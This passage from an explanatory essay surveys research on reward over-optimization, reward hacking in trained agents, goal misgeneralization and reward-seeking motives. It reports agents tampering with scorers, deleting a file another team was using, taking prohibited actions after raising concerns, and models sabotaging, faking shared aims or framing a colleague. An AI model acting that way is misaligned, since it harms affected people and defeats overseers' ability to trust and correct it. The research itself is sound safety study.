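Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an equivalent result and conclude that the effect of reward error grows exponentially as the penalty shrinks. In the example, the factor $e^{\nu/\lambda}$ for C is 7.4 at λ = 1, 55 at 0.5 and about 3,000 at 0.25. The loss grows more slowly, from 0.13 to 0.46 to 0.90, because the denominator grows too, and the loss cannot exceed the range of the intended reward.

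The result assumes that both policies are exactly optimal for their own rewards, with the same λ and the same reference model. It therefore describes a perfect optimizer given a flawed reward, and PPO and GRPO fell well short of optimal in the same paper's experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound the loss using the reward's root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses, but the bound is loose. For rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.5, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of about one standard deviation of the intended reward.

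At a given λ, errors in the reward do harm only if they are related to response quality. If the errors are statistically independent of the intended reward, the formula gives a loss of zero. Optimizing the noise moves the policy further from the reference model, but the policy still produces good responses as often as it would with a correct reward. Better optimization then always increases the intended reward, though by less than the training curve suggests. The intended reward can fall only if the training reward overrates poor responses in particular.

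Such errors can survive even when the reward model fits its data perfectly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of raters who compare answers that use a search tool only with each other, and direct answers only with each other. The data include no comparisons between the two groups, so the reward model can raise every score in one group by the same arbitrary amount without fitting the data any worse. A strong optimizer would then move all of the policy's probability to that group.

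Disagreement between users causes a different error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies it with tools from voting theory. In the paper's model, users comparing two answers are more likely to choose the one they value more, and the probability rises with the difference in value. Suppose 60% of users value answer X at 0.3 and Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher average value, 0.40 against 0.18. If users are fairly consistent (a setting of 10 in the model), X still wins 57% of comparisons, so a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks X first. A perfect optimizer without a penalty would always answer X. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee the best average value, and that standard training on a single reward model can do much worse than the best alternative.

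### The gold reward experiments

Measuring over-optimization with people is expensive because researchers have to collect new judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

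The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where α and β are constants that differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve, fitted on up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formulas put the peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for RL. If they held far enough, all the gain would be gone at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for RL.

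RL was much less efficient than best-of-n because it needed a larger KL divergence for the same improvement. But when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, RL eventually reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-n also nearly matched the exact optimum in experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. So the method that optimizes the training reward more efficiently does not necessarily reach the best intended reward, although Gao and colleagues' result comes from one setup with PPO and no KL penalty.

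Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in algorithms that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The RL formula also fitted their win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Because these algorithms use neither PPO nor a critic, PPO and its critic can't be the general cause of over-optimization.

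Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, a policy at KL divergence $K$ from its starting point, trained on $M$ comparisons, can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

in intended reward, where σ is the standard deviation of that reward and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this ceiling, however good the optimizer is. More data raises it slowly, since squaring the number of comparisons adds only about 41%.

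They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, though plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory makes the severe simplification that the rewards of different responses are independent, so judging one response gives no information about another. The experiments also used best-of-n and reweighted samples instead of training a policy. Because RL uses up KL divergence so much faster, a limit set from these results would not apply directly to PPO or GRPO.

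### Early stopping and KL penalties

If the intended reward rises and then falls during training, the obvious protection is to stop at the peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than stopping early would. The gold score, which represents the intended reward, levelled off earlier with the penalty, but at any given KL divergence it was the same with or without it. The proxy score was higher with the penalty, so the penalty improved optimization of the training reward without improving the gold score. They warn that this could depend on PPO's settings. Lambert views the penalty more favourably, saying that a stronger one reduces over-optimization at a given KL divergence but requires more training steps.

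PPO's limit on the size of each update also slowed the policy's movement and appeared to cause less over-optimization than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues could not explain why, but this is one case where a feature of the optimizer seems to have protected the intended reward.

Developers who want to stop at the peak can't locate it from the training reward alone. One method is to split the preference data, train a reward model on each part, and use only one of them to train the language model. Lambert describes such an experiment, in which gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. But the second model can share the first one's mistakes. If raters prefer confident prose to accurate prose, both models will learn to reward confident prose, and both scores will keep rising. Averaging several reward models has the same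 limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging $n$ models reduces the damage at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, provided that the models' errors average to zero.

KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much harm a policy can do. Suppose a model learns to cheat on one prompt in a hundred, and its probability of cheating on those prompts rises from 0.001 to 1. This adds 6.9 to the KL divergence on each of those prompts but only 0.07 to the average over all prompts, an increase too small for most penalties to prevent. Runs that use automatic checkers often have no KL penalty at all.

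Correcting the reward during training avoids the trade-off. If developers collect new feedback and retrain the reward model $k$ times over the same total distance $d$, the RL formula implies an extra gold score of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add across rounds. Because the gain comes from a better reward, a stronger optimizer can use it.

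### Is a weak optimizer a safeguard?

A developer who doubts the reward might reasonably prefer an optimizer that keeps the model close to what it already does. Many reward exploits are rare at first, and a run can reinforce only what it samples, so it may never find them.

But the same weakness also keeps a model from learning good behaviour that is rare at first, because the update rule doesn't distinguish it from a rare exploit. This happened in the lock game, where the reward was correct.

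The protection also weakens as training grows. The lock game's formula for the number of groups with at least one rare success applies equally to exploits. If a model finds an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the exploit will appear in about 8 of 10,000 groups of eight, and in about 80 of 100,000 groups. In the lock game, a similar increase raised the chance of learning the behaviour from about 10% to 90%. The thresholds may differ for large models, but more training, larger groups and better exploration all make a model more likely to learn an exploit. Gao and colleagues add that their curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

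An imperfect optimizer can also exploit a flawed reward more than a perfect one would. The original GRPO with a KL penalty ignores the size of reward differences, so it can make a slightly favoured answer far more likely than the exact optimum would. If that slight difference is an error in the reward model, a better optimizer would bring the language model closer to what the developers intended.

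### How often current models cheat

Trained models do find exploits. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks as agents. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Rates differ widely even within one company, as two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

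The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for actions that broke a task's rules or went outside its scope. None of its prompts told the models to cheat. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds, because its automated monitor can miss cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. AISI warns that the harm from cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate of cheating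 stays constant.

How often agents cheat depends on the test conditions as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. By comparison, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated themselves. Training cannot explain that difference, since the same models took part in both conditions.

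### Telling a faulty reward from a faulty optimizer

These rates alone don't show whether the reward or the optimizer is at fault. A model may cheat because its training reward favored cheating and the optimizer worked well. It may also cheat because the reward discouraged cheating but training failed to remove a habit from pretraining, or because the update rule amplified a small flaw. A low rate could likewise reflect a sound reward or an optimizer that never found the exploit. Comparing the 20 models Gray Swan tested doesn't isolate the cause, because they differ in data, rewards and algorithms all at once. Lambert also calls it an open question which errors cause over-optimization, and lists optimization error among the candidates.

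A controlled comparison would train the same starting model on the same tasks with each combination of two checkers and two optimizers. One checker would reward a known exploit, and the other would be identical except that it would not reward that exploit. One optimizer would be the usual one, and the other would come measurably closer to the reward-optimal policy, for example through larger groups, more updates and matched sampling software. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has suitable tasks, with planted exploits that software can detect reliably. The table gives the likely source of several patterns of cheating.

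| Flawed checker, usual optimizer | Flawed checker, better optimizer | Repaired checker, usual optimizer | Repaired checker, better optimizer | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Low | The reward |
| Low | High | Low | Low | The reward, with the weak optimizer hiding it |
| High | Low | Low | Low | An optimizer that amplifies a flaw in the reward |
| High | Low | High | Low | The optimizer |
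| High | High | High | High | The starting model or the test |

Each cell would need several random seeds, because runs can end at opposite extremes when a behaviour starts out rare. Given Vaid's results, every run would have to use the same test prompts. Comparing the optimizers at equal training reward would also help, since the better one may produce more cheating simply because training has progressed further.

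Samples from the starting model would show how much cheating the flawed reward accounts for. Suppose the model solves a task honestly in 30% of attempts, cheats in 2% and fails the rest, and the checker accepts both honest solutions and cheats. With a very small KL penalty, the reward-optimal policy keeps the same ratio of honest solutions to cheats, so it cheats in 2 of every 32 attempts, or about 6%. On a task the model can never solve honestly, the same policy cheats almost every time. If a trained model cheated in 40% of attempts at the first task, the flawed checker would account for only about 6 percentage points of that. The rest would have to come from the optimizer, chance, or habits learned on tasks the model could not solve honestly.

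## Do optimizer errors tell us what goals a model has acquired?

We can infer very little about a model's goals from optimizer errors alone. They show that the model could have earned more reward. A goal is an outcome that the model's choices would keep favouring if circumstances changed, and even a perfect optimizer wouldn't determine which outcome that is. People have still drawn three conflicting conclusions from unstable training: that the model probably won't pursue reward, that its goals will be arbitrary, and that only its competence will suffer.

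### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target of a trained agent, contrary to the common view that a capable RL agent will try to maximize reward because that is what RL is for. In a policy-gradient method, reward only sets the size and direction of an update, and the update strengthens whatever computations led to a well-rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot has been processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the rules that detect rubbish and grab it. Training would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if such a plan had already influenced what the robot did. A robot that had acquired the goal of clearing rubbish would have a reason not to press the button itself, because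 doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

Turner also rejected the appeal to convergence theorems, some of which imply that an agent will eventually find and take the most rewarding actions available, however remote. Applied to people, that would mean everyone ends up addicted to drugs. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and a real agent also leaves many actions untried. Only this part of the argument depends on the optimizer falling short, so the rest would hold even if PPO converged perfectly.

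*When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The objection is most convincing for programs that search through possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward. PPO and GRPO train a network to choose actions directly, so they fit Turner's description better.

Turner has since withdrawn one of the original arguments, that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen. Language models read about reward during pretraining, so they can already reason about it when RL begins. Turner's estimate of how likely models are to pursue reward has risen since 2022, but Turner still does not expect ordinary RL to produce this behavior spontaneously. On this view, a model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended solution, which is different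 from wanting the reward signal itself.

### A perfect score with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

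Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that in a later version of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, so it probably reached most of those coins by accident while moving right.

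Better optimization on the same levels could not have fixed this. Suppose the developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin. In every training level, the two rewards would have been equal at every step, so with the same random seed, both runs would have had the same gradients and produced identical weights. We therefore cannot use a convergence theorem to predict which of the two goals the agent will learn.

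In language model training, a KL penalty makes the best policy unique on the training prompts, but the training objective has no term for any other prompt. The model's behavior on other prompts depends on how the network generalizes.

Changing the training levels can help an agent learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test. In such training, an agent that always runs right would miss only about 1% of the total reward if it hit randomly placed coins by accident about half the time. An agent whose training stalled at 99% of the maximum reward could therefore still have the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to reach coins placed anywhere.

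Langosco and colleagues also examined the actor and the critic separately. The critic predicted much more reward near the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. They then made the end wall passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, although the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall. PPO uses the critic only during training, so the critic could not have stopped the agent there. A critic's errors therefore do not reveal the policy's goal, even though the critic helped to train the policy.

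### How training could favour reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the same mechanism as Turner but reach a less reassuring conclusion. They treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the actions it favours lead training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward:

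- A reward-seeker wants reward, or something very close to it, for its own sake.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as power after training, and earns reward so that developers will deploy it.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the user in conversation.

If the reward has errors, the motive that developers intended earns less reward than any of the other three. For example, a model that aims only to pass valid tests will earn less than one that also passes the faulty tests. A perfect optimizer would therefore select against the intended motive, but it would not favour any one of the other three. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the outcome among those three to depend on what they call implicit priors, which include the habits learned in pretraining and any tendency of networks to learn simple motives. They also expect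 training to stop short of optimal behaviour, so a model could still learn a motive that earns less than the maximum.

A general motive has an advantage over a kludge of habits when a model meets an unfamiliar task. The model may have no habit that fits, but it may still be able to work out what the grader will accept. Training then strengthens this reasoning about graders, which can help on the next unfamiliar task as well.

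*Physics of RL* (2026) turns this idea into a toy model. Each response either includes reasoning about reward or does not. Let $q$ be the share that does, and let $s_1$ and $s_0$ be the average rewards with and without such reasoning. In the simplest case, the gradient of expected reward with respect to the log odds of $q$ is

$$q(1-q)(s_1-s_0).$$

If 1% of responses reason about reward and succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 50% of the time, the gradient is about 0.001. It would be 25 times larger if half of responses reasoned about reward. While the share is small, nearly all of the model's practice is at solving tasks directly. If direct solutions become equally successful during that period, $s_1-s_0$ falls to zero and reward-seeking stops growing.

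More varied training can favor reward-seeking. If reasoning about reward carries over from one environment to another, every environment in which it helps will strengthen it in all of them. In the simulations, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still win when there were more environments. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills do. Nobody has measured either in a real training run.

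The toy model also suggests that an optimizer error only delays the outcome if it slows all the learning rates equally. An error can change which motive wins if it slows one kind of learning more than another, or if training stops before the slower kind catches up.

### Does instability make reward-seeking unlikely?

Optimizer errors arguably tell us something about a model's goals. One reason to expect a model to seek reward is that doing so earns the most reward in every environment. That reason is much weaker if training never gets near the maximum. A run can also strengthen only the behavior it samples, so it may never reinforce reasoning about the grader, even though that would earn more reward.

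But training can strengthen reward-seeking without reaching the optimum, as long as reward-seeking earns more reward than the alternatives during training. Some language models already reason about graders often enough for this to happen. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested four checkpoints from the RL run behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These checkpoints had no safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released.

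A model whose goal is to help its user behaves the same as one whose goal is to please the grader when the user and the grader want the same thing. To distinguish these goals, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what graders and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. They trained the second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style that its documents attributed to the grader. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour of an AI in the text.

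The tendency to follow the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, increased from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This difference makes it less likely that later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then either break the promise or fail its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

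| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is closer to Turner's idea of pursuing reward than ordinary cheating is, because the model gave up the task for the grader's approval. But it did not interfere with the reward signal, and the documents may have made honesty more salient in general. The method also does not show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

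Højmark and colleagues tested only one RL run, mostly on short programming tasks. They first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader.

Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that imperfect training makes reward-seeking unlikely. They do not show that reward-seeking is inevitable, or how a better optimizer would have affected it.

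### What models learn from cheating

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only a few tricks, or it might start to misbehave more widely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported wider misbehavior in models trained on the company's own coding environments. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models that had discovered ways to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, including by committing sabotage and pretending to share their developers' aims.

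Golechha and colleagues at AISI tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and a GRPO variant. Their programming environment accepted three cheats, including ending the program before any test ran. The models learned to cheat in most settings, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent and appeared mostly in a few evaluations, including one in which the model can frame a human colleague to expand its own role.

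In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. After just 24 updates, the runs that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. These runs also scored higher on a set of misalignment tests, while runs that never learned to cheat did not.

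Adding a few sentences to the training prompt, called an inoculation prompt, to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented the wider effect. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. The reward and the algorithm were the same with and without this addition, so neither can explain the difference. What the model learned depended on what cheating meant in context. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such prompts on their models, so the remedy may not work everywhere.

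In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported a different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wider range of environments without telling them about the cheats beforehand. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. But six tests of wider misbehaviour found almost none that training had added. Partway through training, they also told the model that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned model. Its reward dipped and then recovered, but no wider misbehaviour appeared.

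They conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and only a weak drive to use them. In new environments, the models often tried one obvious exploit and gave up, even when they could have found the file that computed the reward. The models' training may also have been too weak to produce a general drive. GPT-OSS began to output random tokens near the end of its run.

Højmark and colleagues interpret similar models differently, as having a broad tendency to satisfy graders. They tested versions of GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. On short Python tasks, the original GPT-OSS used a style 33 percentage points more often when told that the grader preferred it than when told that the grader preferred the alternative. In the cheating version, the difference was 86 points. For Kimi, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The two findings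 are compatible if the models readily do what they believe a grader wants but make little effort to find out what that is.

### Does instability make goals arbitrary?

Some of this evidence suggests that chance affects what a model learns. Golechha and colleagues taught a 7B model about the cheats through invented documents, then trained it twice with the same settings but different random seeds. One version framed its colleague in 65% of tests, the other in 39%. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, chance could also decide whether a run learned to cheat at all, and wider misbehaviour followed only if it did. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to explore first can determine what it finally learns.

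But a goal that is hard to predict from the reward can still be predictable from the whole history of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to find objects of a given shape and colour in mazes. Most agents trained first on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, which it had not been trained to choose between, and recorded which one it reached first, using 276 different pairs.

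Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs not used to fit them. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, and a feature that both goals shared could prevent the agent from learning to value a new feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences.

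Brown and Young also predicted many of these preferences without training an agent. Their method applies ordinary gradient ascent to a few variables that represent how much the agent values each feature. It does not simulate PPO's clipping or critic errors, so those details were apparently not needed for useful predictions in this setting.

The same rules may not hold elsewhere. In an earlier maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Language models have far more possible goals, and nobody has a comparable list of features for them.

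A model could also acquire arbitrary goals even if training were stable. If it is capable enough to earn full reward whatever its long-term goal, the reward can't select for one such goal over another. This problem gets worse as the model gets better at earning reward, so a perfect optimizer would not remove it.

### Does instability affect only competence?

This is the most plausible of the three conclusions when a run collapses. A model that outputs nonsense has lost abilities, and its failures are weak evidence of what it would pursue if it still had them. Langosco and colleagues formalize this distinction by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward than if it is following an arbitrary policy. In a grid-world test, an agent that headed competently for the wrong square had a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one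 that got stuck.

Many optimizer artifacts are also habits rather than goals. A model that writes more Python after training on random rewards, for example, isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

But a small loss of reward can reflect a different goal rather than a small loss of competence. When the coin is placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels, an agent that always runs to the right misses only about 1% of the reward that a coin-seeking agent gets. An optimizer that neglects rare situations could therefore leave the agent highly competent at the wrong thing. Whether a language model learns to cheat can also depend on exploration, and learning to cheat sometimes affects its behaviour far outside the training tasks.

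Changes to the training procedure can affect a model's reasoning as well as its performance. Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty while keeping the task reward fixed. With a coefficient of 0.02, a 32B model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often contained claims that it was solving the problem honestly. They also found that broader misbehaviour was more common without the penalty, although a 7B model's overall rates were nearly equal, at 4.0% without it and 4.3% with it. The experiment comes close to testing the optimizer, but a KL penalty changes the objective itself.

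None of these studies varied only the optimizer and then measured the model's goals. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) compared three algorithms in one setup, but it measured only task performance. GRPO improved the overall score by 2.83%, CISPO by 3.23% and DAPO by 3.84%. CISPO and DAPO were almost equal on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones DAPO gained 3.69% and CISPO 2.82%. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score best. We could not tell from matching accuracy whether the two methods had produced the same goals.

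The previous section's comparison of optimizers could also test for differences in goals, if every run used the same reward. Researchers would give each trained model the contrasting documents about graders and users, along with the tests for wider misbehaviour. If the results varied more between optimizers than between seeds, the choice of optimizer would have changed what the model pursues and not just how well it performs.
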